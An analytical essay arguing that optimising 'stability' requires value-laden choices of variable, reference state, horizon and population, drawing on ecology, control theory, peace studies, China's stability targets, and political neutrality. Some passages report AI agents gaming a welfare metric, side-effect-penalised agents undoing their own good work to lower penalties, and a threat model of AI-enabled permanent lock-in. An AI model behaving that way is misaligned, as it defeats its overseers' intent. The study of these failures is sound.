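# Whether a decision system can optimise stability without choosing values

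## The question, and an example with two policies

Stability is one of the most common goals of public policy. Central banks try to keep prices stable, financial supervisors try to stop banks from failing together, and governments promise stable jobs and a stable supply of energy. Much of this work uses formal models, in which an official or a computer program scores each available policy and recommends the one with the best score. A *decision system* is anything that chooses in this way, whether a committee, an institution or an AI system.

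The question is whether a decision system can pursue stability neutrally. An instruction to keep things stable might leave only technical work to do, or it might require whoever carries it out to decide whose interests matter, and how much. When a thermostat holds a room at 20 degrees, someone has chosen that temperature, and people who share an office quarrel about such choices, even though nobody thinks of the thermostat as taking sides.

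### The parts of an optimisation problem

To optimise is to pick the option that does best by a stated measure. *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023) divides the task into three parts. The *decision variable* is whatever the decision-maker can set, such as a tax rate, a delivery route or the choice between two plans. The *constraints* are conditions an option must meet to be considered, such as a budget. The *objective function* is the formula that gives each possible outcome the score the decision system tries to raise. In symbols, the task is to find the decision x that maximises f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0, where f is the objective function and g and h express the constraints.

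When the system tries to lower the score instead, the formula is called a *loss function*. The textbook example is fitting a straight line to scattered data. The decision variables are the line's slope and intercept, which are unconstrained, and the loss is the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the data points.

A decision system can treat a goal as an objective or as a constraint. An objective ranks all the options, while a constraint only sorts them into admissible and inadmissible. Laufer and colleagues point out that a constraint gives no reason to prefer one admissible option over another. A government could treat stability as an objective by seeking the most stable economy it can get, or as a constraint by seeking the richest economy that stays within some limit on instability. Either way, it needs a *stability metric*, a rule that turns a system's history into one number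 for how stable it was.

### Why stability looks like a technical goal

Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, called goals that everybody shares valence issues and distinguished them from position issues, on which voters want different things. Magyar, Wagner and Zur (2023), in *Party strategies*, illustrate the difference with the economy. All voters want a strong economy, so the state of the economy is a valence issue, but whether to strengthen it by raising taxes and benefits or by cutting them is a position issue. Stability seems to be a valence issue too, since hardly anyone campaigns for instability. If everybody agrees on a goal, it is natural to let experts decide how to reach it.

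This picture may make stability look better than it is. Two people who both want stable incomes may want different things, since one may mean incomes that never fall and the other incomes that recover quickly after a fall. Using the same word hides their disagreement about the goal. People who approve of stability also tend to assume that the condition being kept stable is a good one. In the mathematical model of public trust in *Stability of AI Governance Systems* (2026), a system can settle at a low level of trust and return there after every shock. According to the paper, this kind of stability does not make the arrangement legitimate or desirable.

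A technical treatment still has an obvious appeal. *The Human Utility Factor* (Kandasamy, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher that has not been peer reviewed, surveys thirty-two instruments for governing AI, from the EU's AI Act to the policies of individual companies. It finds that none sets an enforceable numerical threshold for the stability of the wider economy and society. It proposes a formula that multiplies agency, wellbeing and economic stability, so that a very low value for any one of them lowers the whole score. Regulators would influence the score through three levers (how far automation goes, how much the state redistributes, and how many people have work) and compute each country's limits from public statistics.

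Kandasamy also ran simulations in which software agents learned by trial and error to raise the score. They found a solution with a lot of automation and little redistribution, which Kandasamy describes as satisfying the metric "while violating its normative intent". Kandasamy suggests fixing this by setting a separate minimum level of redistribution. That may well be a good fix, but Kandasamy's judgement that the agents' solution was bad came from outside the formula.

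### The settings of a stability metric

The European Central Bank (ECB) illustrates what somebody has to decide before "keep it stable" becomes a number. The EU treaties make price stability its primary objective. Its Governing Council, which decides monetary policy, has made the remaining decisions, which are recorded in the bank's strategy statement (ECB, 2025).

- *Variable* (what is to stay steady): the Harmonised Index of Consumer Prices. The Council believes that including the costs of owning one's home would better represent the inflation that households face, but it uses estimates of those costs only as a cross-check.
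- *Reference state* (the condition against which departures count as instability): inflation of 2% a year. The Council regards a shortfall as just as undesirable as an overshoot.
- *Time*: "the medium term", with no number of years attached.
- *People*: those of the euro area.

Prices that rise by 2% a year are about 22% higher after ten years, which is not what a newcomer would expect "stable" to mean. The Council aims above zero to leave room to cut interest rates in a slump, to keep a margin of safety against falling prices, and to allow for bias in how inflation is measured. These reasons are partly factual, so settings need not be arbitrary. But they also depend on aims, such as being able to fight a slump, that the term "price stability" does not include.

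Any stability metric needs the same four settings. The setting for time has two parts. The *time horizon* is how far ahead outcomes count toward the score, and the *time scale* is how fast a fluctuation is, from days to generations. *Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026), a position paper on the design of AI systems, asks for something close to this list. Before a system acts, it should be explicit how far ahead consequences count and for whom, and neither may silently shrink to nothing. Chang's example is a social media platform that maximises engagement. Its objective counts what users do now but omits their later health and everyone who does not use the platform. Chang also asks for a third item, the boundary beyond which a loss cannot be undone, which many stability metrics have no separate setting for.

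### The argument in four premises

The case against neutrality can now take the form of an argument.

1. A stability metric yields a number only after someone has set the variable, the reference state, the time and the people.
2. Different defensible settings rank the available policies differently.
3. Facts and logic do not pick the settings.
4. To pick them on other grounds, in a way that favours some people's interests, is not neutral.

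*Conclusion:* no decision system can optimise stability neutrally.

Without the word "defensible", premise 2 would be trivial, since a metric that counted only the mayor's income could put policies in almost any order. A setting is defensible if an informed person could propose it for a reason connected with what the stability is for. Premise 2 is therefore tied to premise 3. If facts and logic ruled out every group of settings except one, only that group would be defensible, and there would be no rival ranking. Premise 4 differs from these because its truth depends on which of several meanings "neutral" is given.

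### An invented town

This example uses an invented town and numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. The town depends on one ageing industry. Permanent workers make up 80% of its population and casual workers 20%. The council is choosing between two policies and looks ahead over six five-year periods. Under "Keep", it subsidises the industry, which holds permanent workers' incomes at 100 for twenty years before they halve. Under "Close", it shuts the industry down in stages, and permanent workers' incomes fall early and then recover.

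| Income in each five-year period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep: permanent workers | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Keep: casual workers | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Close: permanent workers | 100 | 80 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Close: casual workers | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The decision variable has two values, Keep and Close. Suppose both meet the only constraint, the town's budget. The council wants stable incomes, so it adopts a loss function that measures instability. For each group, the function adds up the changes in income from one period to the next, counting falls and rises equally. It then multiplies each total by the group's share of the population and adds the two results. A lower score is better.

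The first horizon is 20 years, which covers periods 1 to 4. Under Keep, permanent workers' incomes do not change, and casual workers' incomes change by 20 three times, for a total of 60. The score is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 60 = 12. Under Close, permanent workers' incomes change by 20, 10 and 10, for a total of 40, and casual workers' incomes do not change. The score is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 0 = 32, so Keep is the more stable policy over this horizon.

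A horizon of 30 years includes the fall from 100 to 50. Under Keep, permanent workers now have a total of 50, and casual workers, with five changes of 20, have a total of 100. Keep's score is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60. Close's score stays at 32 because nothing changes in its last two periods. With the lower score, Close is the more stable policy.

Now go back to 20 years and count casual workers only. Keep scores 60 and Close scores 0.

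| Settings | Keep | Close | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 20 years | 12 | 32 | Keep |
| Everyone, 30 years | 60 | 32 | Close |
| Casual workers only, 20 years | 60 | 0 | Close |

It is easy to find a reason for each row. A council might stop at 20 years because it distrusts forecasts beyond that, or go on to 30 because that is closer to the length of a working life. It might look only at casual workers because the people with the lowest incomes have the least to fall back on. The formula and the forecasts are the same in every row.

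The ranking at each horizon would stay the same if the council counted only falls in income and ignored rises. The scores for everyone would then be 4 for Keep and 16 for Close over 20 years, and 48 for Keep and 16 for Close over 30 years. The choice of horizon also matters for goals other than stability. A council that wanted the highest average income would also prefer Keep with a 20-year horizon and Close with a 30-year horizon. The row for casual workers isolates steadiness better, because their average income is 50 under both policies and only the size of the swings differs.

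The example supports premise 2 by showing that a reversal can happen with an ordinary metric and ordinary settings, though an invented town cannot show how often reversals happen in practice. No reversal appeared in an experiment with AI agents. In *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026) placed six agents run by a language model in a small simulated world for 40 turns and searched for written rules that would raise a "Societal Stability Score". The score is 0.5 times productivity, plus 0.3 times the share of agents that survive, minus 0.2 times the frequency of conflict, with a minimum of zero. Kumar and colleagues grant that any specific formula for social welfare needs value judgements, so they varied the three weights. In all 27 combinations, the rules their search had found ranked first, a set telling agents to be helpful,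 harmless and honest ranked second, and a set that encouraged sabotage ranked last.

In Kumar and colleagues' results, 91% of the work was completed under the winning rules and 30% under the runner-up, with equal survival and no conflict under either. The runner-up did better than the sabotage rules on all three components. When one option is at least as good on every component and better on one, no positive weights can reverse the order, so the 27 trials could hardly have come out otherwise. A fourth set of rules, written by the language model Claude 4.5 Opus, was more productive than the helpful, harmless and honest set (51% against 30%) but led to some conflict (9% against none). The order of those two would reverse if conflict weighed more than about 2.3 times as much as productivity, and Kumar and colleagues tried no weights near that.

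They also varied only the metric's weights. The simulation removes the least productive agent every ten turns regardless of the rules, so four of the six are gone by the end. This limits the score to 0.6, and the winning rules averaged 0.556. A society that has lost two thirds of its members can therefore score close to the maximum for stability.

So premise 2 holds when choosing between policies means trading one group's steadiness, or one period's, against another's, as in the town. It fails when one policy is at least as steady as its rivals by every defensible metric, and in those cases the argument gives no reason to doubt that a system could find the steadiest policy neutrally.

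The town illustrates premise 1 but doesn't test premises 3 and 4. Someone could accept every figure in the tables and still say that facts determine the right time horizon, because the council can foresee the fall in the fifth period and a 20-year score that omits it is a worse measurement. This objection has some force against the first row but is much harder to make against the third, since a council that counts only casual workers has not overlooked any fact about the others. Whether that council is still neutral is a separate question, and the answer could depend on why it counts only casual workers, for example whether a law requires it to.

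## What "stability" means, and compared with what

Ecology is a good test of premise 1, that someone has to choose the settings of a stability metric. Ecologists have studied the stability of lakes, forests and animal populations since the 1950s, and have disagreed about what "stability" means for almost as long.

### The ecologists' checklist

Grimm and Wissel (1997) collected 163 definitions of 70 stability concepts in *Babel, or the ecological stability discussions*. They concluded that "stability" on its own is too ambiguous to be useful and proposed three narrower terms. *Constancy* means staying essentially unchanged, *resilience* means returning to the reference state after a temporary disturbance, and *persistence* means continuing to exist through time.

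Grimm and Wissel give a checklist of six features for describing the situation to which one of these terms is applied: the variable of interest, the level of description (such as one population or a whole community of species), the reference state, the disturbance, and the spatial and temporal scales. A claim about stability holds only for the situation it describes, and they warn against inferring from it that the whole system is stable.

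Premise 1 also includes the variable, the reference state and the time, but it omits the disturbance. The metric for the invented town measured constancy, which can be assessed without specifying a disturbance. Resilience cannot, since a town may recover quickly from a flood but slowly from the closure of its largest employer. Premise 1 therefore understates how much someone has to decide.

The forests of eastern Canada show why the entries matter. Holling (1973), in *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems*, describes their history with the spruce budworm, an insect that attacks balsam fir. For decades at a time, predators and parasites keep the budworm very rare. When several dry years coincide with a mature stand of fir, the budworm escapes this control and destroys most of the mature fir, and then its own numbers collapse. Six such outbreaks had occurred since the early 1700s.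 Two ecologists could fill in the checklist for this forest as follows.

| Checklist entry | First ecologist | Second ecologist |
|---|---|---|
| Variable | number of budworms | which species are present |
| Level of description | one population | the whole community |
| Reference state | the low numbers between outbreaks | budworm, its enemies, fir, spruce and birch living together |
| Disturbance | dry years when the fir is mature | dry years when the fir is mature |
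| Spatial scale | one stand of trees | the region |
| Temporal scale | several decades | since the early 1700s |
| Verdict | unstable | stable |

Both verdicts are correct, and they are connected. Fir crowds out spruce and birch between budworm outbreaks, and the outbreaks give spruce and birch a chance to recover. According to Holling, the forest would lose both to competition if the outbreaks never happened.

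The first ecologist is testing constancy and the second persistence, but even when the property stays the same, the result can depend on how long someone observes. Six outbreaks in about 270 years is roughly one every 45 years. Someone who counted budworms for twenty quiet years would find their numbers constant, but someone who kept counting for a century would not.

### Fast return and the size of a shock

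Holling drew a more general distinction from such cases, between a system's ability to return to equilibrium after a disturbance and the amount of change it can absorb while the relationships within it stay the same. A system has more of the first property the faster it returns and the less it fluctuates. Ecologists often call the first property *engineering resilience* and the second *ecological resilience*. Holling called the first "stability", so he could describe the budworm forest as highly unstable and enormously resilient.

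A system can look steady while losing its ecological resilience. From 1898 to 1940, fishers on Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year. Catches then rose for four years before the population collapsed, almost to extinction by the 1950s. The trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, a predator that had spread through the Great Lakes after the Welland Canal was built, although there were still very few lampreys at the time. Holling argues that decades of fishing had left the trout unable to withstand even a small extra loss, without any obvious sign of trouble, and that some other shock would have caused the collapse if the lamprey had not come. He concedes that catch records exaggerate how sudden such collapses are, and one lake's history cannot prove his explanation. But the fishery would have scored well for some forty years on a metric that measured only how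 steady the catch was, even though it was close to failing.

Van Meerbeek, Jucker and Svenning (2021), in *Unifying the concepts of stability and resilience in ecology*, try to bring the two ideas into one vocabulary. They split stability into five properties:

- *resistance*, how little a system changes under a disturbance;
- *resilience*, how fast it returns;
- *recovery*, whether it returns fully;
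- *latitude*, how far one can push a variable before the system can no longer recover;
- *tolerance*, how strong a disturbance it can take.

A system can be very stable in one sense and much less so in another. For example, it may hardly move under most shocks but take very long to return once something has moved it. For this reason, Van Meerbeek and colleagues reject attempts to measure ecological stability with a single number. They leave constancy and persistence out of the definition because a system may have stayed the same only because nothing disturbed it. Managers of American national parks, for example, kept forests constant by putting out small fires, but this let fuel build up for huge ones, so slow fluctuations replaced fast ones.

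A better vocabulary removes the disagreements that came from using one word for several things, but it does not settle which property matters most when they conflict. Such conflicts may be rarer than a list of five properties suggests, because some of the properties rise and fall together in practice. Van Meerbeek and colleagues' definition also contains a choice that not everyone would make, since it counts an ecosystem as stable if it keeps its function, structure and identity, even if its species change. That may suit a manager who wants a forest to go on storing carbon, but a botanist who wants to save one rare orchid would choose a different variable.

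### The mathematical definition

Physicists and engineers use a stricter definition, which the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov published in 1892. Justus (2008), in *Ecological and Lyapunov Stability*, sets it out. Let x(t) be the state of a system at time t, written as a list of numbers, and let x* be an *equilibrium*, a state in which the system stays if nothing disturbs it. Then x* is Lyapunov stable if

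for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that, if ‖x(t₀) − x*‖ < δ, then ‖x(t) − x*‖ < ε for all t ≥ t₀.

The double bars stand for distance, and t₀ is the moment just after a disturbance. Let ε be any limit, however small, on how far the system may stray from x*. If x* is stable, there is a distance δ, no greater than ε, such that a system pushed less than δ away from x* will never stray as far as ε. If the system also approaches x* over time, x* is *asymptotically* stable.

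This definition applies to an equilibrium, and one system can have several. Yang and Sharma (2020), in *A tutorial on the stability and bifurcation analysis of the electromechanical behaviour*, use the equation dy/dt = sin y, in which the quantity y changes at a rate equal to its own sine. The equilibria are the points where sin y is zero, such as 0 and π. Just above 0, sin y is positive, so y moves away from 0, and that equilibrium is unstable. Around π, sin y is positive just below and negative just above, so y moves towards π from both sides, and that equilibrium is stable. Asking whether "the system" is stable therefore makes no sense until someone says which equilibrium they mean. Once they have chosen one, the equation determines whether it is stable, regardless of what they prefer.

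The definition also depends on a measure of distance, or *norm*, usually the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Yang and Sharma report that in a system with a finite number of variables, an equilibrium that is stable in one norm is stable in all of them, so an analyst cannot change the verdict by switching to a norm that gives some variables more weight. Any two norms in such a system differ by at most a constant factor, and choosing a smaller δ makes up for the difference. The result does not hold for systems that vary continuously through space, such as a fluid or a bending beam. As *Alternative passive maps in the Brayton-Moser framework* (2018) points out, an engineer who claims that such a system is stable has to specify the norm.

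In a finite system, two people who weigh the variables differently will still agree on whether an equilibrium is stable, so that judgement is neutral between their weightings. This neutrality is of limited help to a decision system, because choosing between policies is usually a matter of degree. Suppose that after a shock one policy leaves group A's income 3 away from its normal level and group B's income 1 away, and another policy leaves them 1 and 3 away. The two policies tie if the groups are weighted equally, and any unequal weights break the tie.

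Leaving a variable out altogether, which no norm does, can change even the verdict on whether a system is stable. Engineers call stability in only some of the variables *partial stability*, and *Partial Exponential Stability Analysis of Slow-fast Systems via Periodic Averaging* (2019) traces the idea back to Lyapunov. *Robust stabilization of discrete-time linear systems requires nonlinear dynamic feedback* (2026) defines it as requiring the chosen variables to stay close to their resting point wherever the other variables start. Suppose a system has two variables, and the first halves at every step while the second doubles. If both start at 1, then after ten steps the first is about 0.001 and the second is 1,024. The system is stable with respect to the first variable but unstable with respect to the pair. The council that counted only casual workers chose to leave variables out in this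 way.

Many ecologists adopted Lyapunov's definition because it is precise and backed by powerful mathematics. Justus argues that it fits ecosystems badly. It covers what happens when something displaces the *variables*, such as the number of animals, while everything else stays the same. A drought or a fire also changes the *parameters*, such as birth rates and how strongly species compete. In one family of predator-prey models, Lyapunov's method shows that a community will return to equilibrium only if it has an even number of species, for which nobody knows a biological reason. The result also requires the effects of predator and prey on each other to be exact opposites, and may no longer hold if those effects change slightly. Justus still thinks Lyapunov stability is plausibly necessary for ecological stability, but it is not sufficient. Similarly, a financial crisis can change how people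 save and hire as well as how much money they have, so a proof that an economy would return to equilibrium after a loss of income may not cover a crisis.

### Baselines for AI agents

AI safety researchers faced the problem of the reference state when they tried to stop AI agents from causing side effects. An agent whose only task is to carry a box across a room has no reason to avoid breaking a vase on the way. One remedy is to penalise the agent more the further the world departs from a *baseline*. The researchers wanted a baseline that would work for any task, so that nobody would have to list everything worth protecting.

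*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) objects that measuring stability against the starting state, the obvious baseline, penalises the agent for changes it did not cause. The agent could then reduce its penalty by preventing other people from moving furniture.

A second possible baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. This *inaction* baseline can penalise a single action repeatedly, because the world continues to differ from the baseline afterwards. It can also reward an agent for undoing its own good work. Suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt. Once it has collected the reward, it can reduce the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, since without the agent the vase would have fallen off and broken.

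The third candidate, *stepwise inaction*, compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at the latest step only. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) uses this baseline but notes that doing nothing can itself be harmful, as when a driver lets go of the wheel. The agent is then not penalised for harm that inaction would also have caused. "Keep following the road" would be a better baseline for a car, but such a baseline is hard to define without knowing the task. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) notes that a stepwise comparison can also miss delayed effects, because by the time the damage happens, the action that caused it is already part of the baseline. Simulating the future helps but still misses some of these effects, so the paper recommends returning to a baseline that runs from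 the beginning of the task.

The 2025 paper, *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, again uses stepwise inaction and penalises only changes for the worse. To find these, the agent imagines several situations and estimates how good each state of the world would be in them, which requires a view of what is good as well as a baseline. The 2018 paper, which measures side effects by how many states the agent can still reach, had already noted that each state might need a weight, because people value being able to reach some states much more than others.

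Each of the three baselines gives results that look wrong in some cases. None of the baselines is wrong in the way a miscalculation is, and the results usually look wrong because of an opinion about who should be responsible for which changes.

### Peace, order and the reference state

People often fight over which reference state a society should be compared with, though few outside the field mind which one a researcher chooses for a simulated vase.

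In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Johan Galtung (1969) distinguished two meanings of peace. *Negative peace* is the absence of direct violence, in which some people injure or kill others. *Positive peace* is the absence of *structural violence*, the harm that comes from unequal power and unequal chances in life even when no one in particular inflicts it. In Galtung's example, a society in which the upper classes live twice as long as the lower ones is violent even if nobody attacks anybody. Such a society may be perfectly stable when measured by negative peace, but it has not yet reached a state worth preserving if the measure is positive peace.

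Martin Luther King Jr. used the same pair of terms in his *Letter from Birmingham Jail* (1963), six years before Galtung's article. Eight white clergymen had called the demonstrations against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, unwise and untimely. King replied that moderates who preferred order to justice were settling for a negative peace. He wrote that the demonstrators had only brought into the open a tension that already existed. If the reference state is Birmingham in the month before the marches, the marches destabilised the city. King took a just society as his standard, and by that standard the city was already in crisis before the marches began.

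On a fair reading of the letter, King and the clergymen both took stability to mean the absence of unrest, and disagreed only about how much it matters compared with justice. That definition is clear, but it makes stability a goal that many people in Birmingham did not share in 1963, and stability had looked like a technical goal because everybody seemed to share it.

The World Bank's indicator "Political Stability and Absence of Violence/Terrorism" comes close to this narrow meaning. It measures perceptions of how likely political instability and politically motivated violence are. A separate indicator, "Voice and Accountability", covers whether citizens can choose their government and speak freely. Keeping the two separate lets a reader see when a country does well on one and badly on the other. Someone who sees only the stability score cannot tell whether a government is secure because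 people are content with it or because it has frightened its opponents into silence.

Sara Meerow and Joshua Newell turn the issue into five questions for city planners, which form the title of their paper, *Urban resilience for whom, what, when, where, and why?* (2016). They apply the questions to a hypothetical plan for parks and other green infrastructure in Los Angeles, where the answers affect how each neighbourhood benefits. Their list shares much of the ecologists' checklist but adds "for whom" and "why". Meerow and Newell want the people affected to negotiate the answers together.

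### Orders that last

Persistence is the hardest of Grimm and Wissel's three properties to accept as a goal without further conditions. Legal segregation in the American South lasted for more than half a century, partly because the states that imposed it kept most black citizens from voting. It was a success by the criterion of persistence. An order like this may even keep most people calm, but that doesn't make it just.

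Unjust orders have ended in the past, but that may be less reassuring in future. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that advanced AI could make it feasible to build institutions that last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human.

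1. Digital storage can preserve a detailed record of an institution's goals, including whole artificial minds that apply those goals to new cases. Error correction and copies in many places protect the record from damage.
2. AI systems could carry out the goals faithfully. If some of them began to drift, the institution could reset them to an earlier state, or have many copies judge a question independently and follow the majority.
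3. If the institution already dominated the world economically and militarily, it could prevent rivals from becoming strong enough to overthrow it.

Forethought also lists what has brought governments down before: foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favour new values, and coups and rebellions. AGI would weaken several of these, because an AI system need not die and an automated army would not change sides unless its goals changed.

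The paper argues that such an institution is feasible and does not try to show that anyone is likely to build one. Its second step is the weakest, as Forethought acknowledges. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI systems reliably follow the goals people intend, and nobody has ruled out every way the systems' goals might drift. The third step also assumes a dominance that no institution now has. Still, the first step is fairly secure, and even a small chance of an unjust order lasting a million years is serious.

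In this paper, "very stable" means having a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. That definition covers a permanent tyranny and a permanent guarantee of human rights equally well, and Forethought treats the desirability of either as a separate question. It suggests that an institution might be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Choosing those sources means deciding which events count as disturbances, an item on the ecologists' checklist. A ruler who asks an AI system for stability in order to hold on to power may regard an election as a disturbance, while a democrat making the same request would want to preserve the order in which elections can remove the ruler.

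### From a measurement to a target

A statement about stability can still be purely factual. "The number of budworms in this stand stayed below a given level from one year to another" is true or false regardless of anyone's values. So is a statement that an economy returned to its earlier level of employment within two years of a given shock. Grimm and Wissel designed their checklist to produce such statements. Once someone has declared every setting, people with opposite values can check the result and agree on it. Premise 1 is compatible with this because it requires only that somebody choose the settings before the measuring begins. A researcher can even choose them just because the data exist.

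When somebody adopts the measured quantity as a goal, the settings determine what a decision system protects and what it may sacrifice. The variable that doubles at every step is a small example. The availability of data is then a poor reason for choosing a setting, because the people a setting leaves out bear the losses. They can accept that the measurement is accurate and still object to the target.

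Carl Minzner, a scholar of Chinese law, described in *Riots and Cover-Ups* (2009) how higher authorities in China set targets for local officials and tied their pay and promotion to the results. Protests counted against the officials, as did petitions that residents took to higher levels of government. Failure on some priority targets, including social stability, could cancel out good performance on everything else.

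Officials could lower the counts by dealing with the grievances or by making sure that nobody recorded them. Minzner found that many concealed incidents or sent staff to intercept petitioners on their way to the capital and bring them home, and that some detained petitioners. Residents also learned that officials feared large, disruptive protests, so the targets gave those whose quiet complaints had failed an incentive to organise one.

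Later research found subtler responses. Ching Kwan Lee and Yonghong Zhang's *The Power of Instability* (2013) describes officials who bargained with protesters and paid them to go home. Yanhua Deng and Kevin O'Brien's *Relational Repression in China* (2013) found that officials sent protesters' relatives and friends to talk them into giving up, and pressured those who failed. Because these studies rest on documents, interviews and local cases, they are good evidence that officials did these things but weaker evidence of how often.

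The Chinese case contains two separate problems. First, officials who conceal protests make the count false. This could happen with any target that carries rewards and penalties, including one that everybody supports, and honest auditors could in principle correct it. Second, even an accurate count measures the wrong thing for anyone who cares about the grievances themselves. A county whose officials have settled every complaint and a county whose residents are afraid to complain can both truthfully report no petitions, and both receive the same grade.

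## What neutrality could mean

Under Premise 4, choosing the settings of a stability metric is not neutral if the choice rests on grounds other than facts and logic and favours some people's interests. This premise is hard to use against at least one stability target, the frequency of an electricity grid. In Europe, the current in the grid completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz). When people use more power than the power stations produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, power stations disconnect to protect their machinery, which makes the shortage worse and can end in a blackout. Grid operators therefore keep the frequency very close to 50 Hz, and almost nobody wants them to do anything else.

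Somebody had to choose 50 Hz as a grid's frequency, because facts and logic don't determine it. North America uses 60 Hz, and Japan uses 50 Hz in the east and 60 Hz in the west because its early power companies bought German generators in the east and American ones in the west. Everyone on a grid benefits from having one frequency that their appliances can rely on, and it matters little to them which one it is. The choice didn't favour one user over another, so premise 4 does not apply, and an operator who holds the grid at 50 Hz is neutral in the everyday sense. How tightly to hold it is more contentious, because a narrower band requires more reserve power stations, which somebody has to pay for.

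### Aim, procedure and effect

Political philosophers have a more exact vocabulary, because many liberals believe that a state should be neutral between its citizens' *conceptions of the good*, or views about what makes a life worth living. Rawls (1988) distinguishes three senses of neutrality in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*.

- *Neutrality of aim*: the state does not intend to favour any conception of the good.
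- *Neutrality of procedure*: it decides by a method that relies on none of them.
- *Neutrality of effect*: its decisions leave none of them better or worse placed.

The grid operator is neutral in aim and procedure, since its rule for holding the frequency at 50 Hz (produce more when it drops and less when it rises) involves no view about how to live. The operator is not neutral in effect, because reliable electricity suits most ways of life but makes things harder for communities such as the Old Order Amish, who refuse to connect to the public grid and have to persuade their children to do the same.

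Rawls gave up neutrality of effect because he thought no society could achieve it. Schools that teach children their rights as citizens will draw some of them away from their parents' religion, even if nobody intends this. All basic institutions have such influences, and he thought it futile to try to counteract them. He still defended neutrality of aim for ways of life that respect other people's rights. Dai and Xiao (2025), in *Embracing Contradiction*, a paper on metrics for responsible AI, read him as showing that the three neutralities cannot all hold together, but he claimed only that neutrality of effect is unachievable, even on its own.

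Joseph Raz set a more demanding standard in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986): being neutral in a conflict means helping or hindering each side to the same degree. Equal treatment does not guarantee this, since a country that sells food to both sides of a war on the same terms helps the hungrier side more. Raz thought strict neutrality impossible in politics, but added that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent". A grid operator whose reliable supply makes life harder for the Amish is much closer to neutral than one who cuts off districts that voted for the opposition.

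As Wall explains in *The legacy of Joseph Raz*, Raz was a perfectionist, someone who believes that the state has a duty to promote the good of its subjects, and he did not conclude that a state should be as neutral as it can. So even liberals disagree about whether a failure to be neutral is a fault. They also disagree about which kind of neutrality to ask for, and according to the encyclopaedia entry *Neutrality, Political*, the answer has to depend on the deeper values that justify wanting neutrality. Someone who thinks that a government insults people when it ranks their ways of life may be satisfied with neutrality of aim, but someone who wants every way of life to have an equal chance of success has to care about effects.

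### When supply falls short

On 9 August 2019, lightning struck a power line in England, and a wind farm and a gas-fired power station lost output almost at once. When the grid's frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, automatic switches cut off about a million customers, including Newcastle airport. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, the British energy regulator, the switches worked as intended, and the frequency was back to normal within minutes. It would have recovered just as well if the switches had cut off a different million customers using the same amount of power.

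Suppose ten districts use 100 megawatts each, and supply is 100 megawatts short for ten hours. The operator can cut off each district in turn for one hour, or one district for all ten hours. Both plans keep the frequency at 50 Hz, so a metric that includes only frequency gives them the same score. But an hour without power is a nuisance to most people, while ten hours spoil the food in their freezers and drain the batteries of medical equipment. The operator needs another reason to choose between the plans, and people's interests conflict over that choice, so premise 4 applies after all.

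### The value-free ideal in science

Perhaps the engineers can stay neutral by forecasting the shortage and the consequences of each plan, then leaving a minister to decide whom to cut off. The German sociologist Max Weber defended this division of labour in *"Objectivity" in Social Science and Social Policy* (1904). He argued that people can use an empirical science to learn how to reach their goals and what they would give up by pursuing them, but not to decide which goals to have.

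Philosophers call a stricter version of this the *value-free ideal*. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) defines it as the view that science is neutral only if non-epistemic values play no role in core scientific practices such as gathering evidence. Non-epistemic values are those, like profit or peace, whose pursuit does not lead to the truth. Under this ideal, scientists may study a disease out of compassion, but they must not let compassion affect how they weigh the evidence.

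Richard Rudner attacked the ideal in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). His argument has four premises.

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis therefore has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, which is a value judgement.

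Scientists make value judgements when they decide how much evidence is enough to accept a claim. We want much more certainty that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Similarly, an engineer who announces that there will be enough power tonight has decided how much risk of a blackout is acceptable.

Richard Jeffrey rejected the first of these premises in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others act on that probability. A doctor deciding whether to give a polio vaccine to a child and a vet deciding whether to give it to a monkey need different levels of certainty that it is safe, so no single verdict would suit both. An engineer following Jeffrey's approach would report a 20% chance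 of a shortage and let others decide what to do about it.

Heather Douglas replied in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that scientists make risky choices long before they have a probability to report. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer, pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the doubtful slides as tumours could lead to needless regulation, while leaving them out could endanger people's health, and the final probability does not show which choice was made. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* summarises Douglas's position as allowing values to help set how much evidence is enough, but not to serve as reasons to accept or reject a claim.

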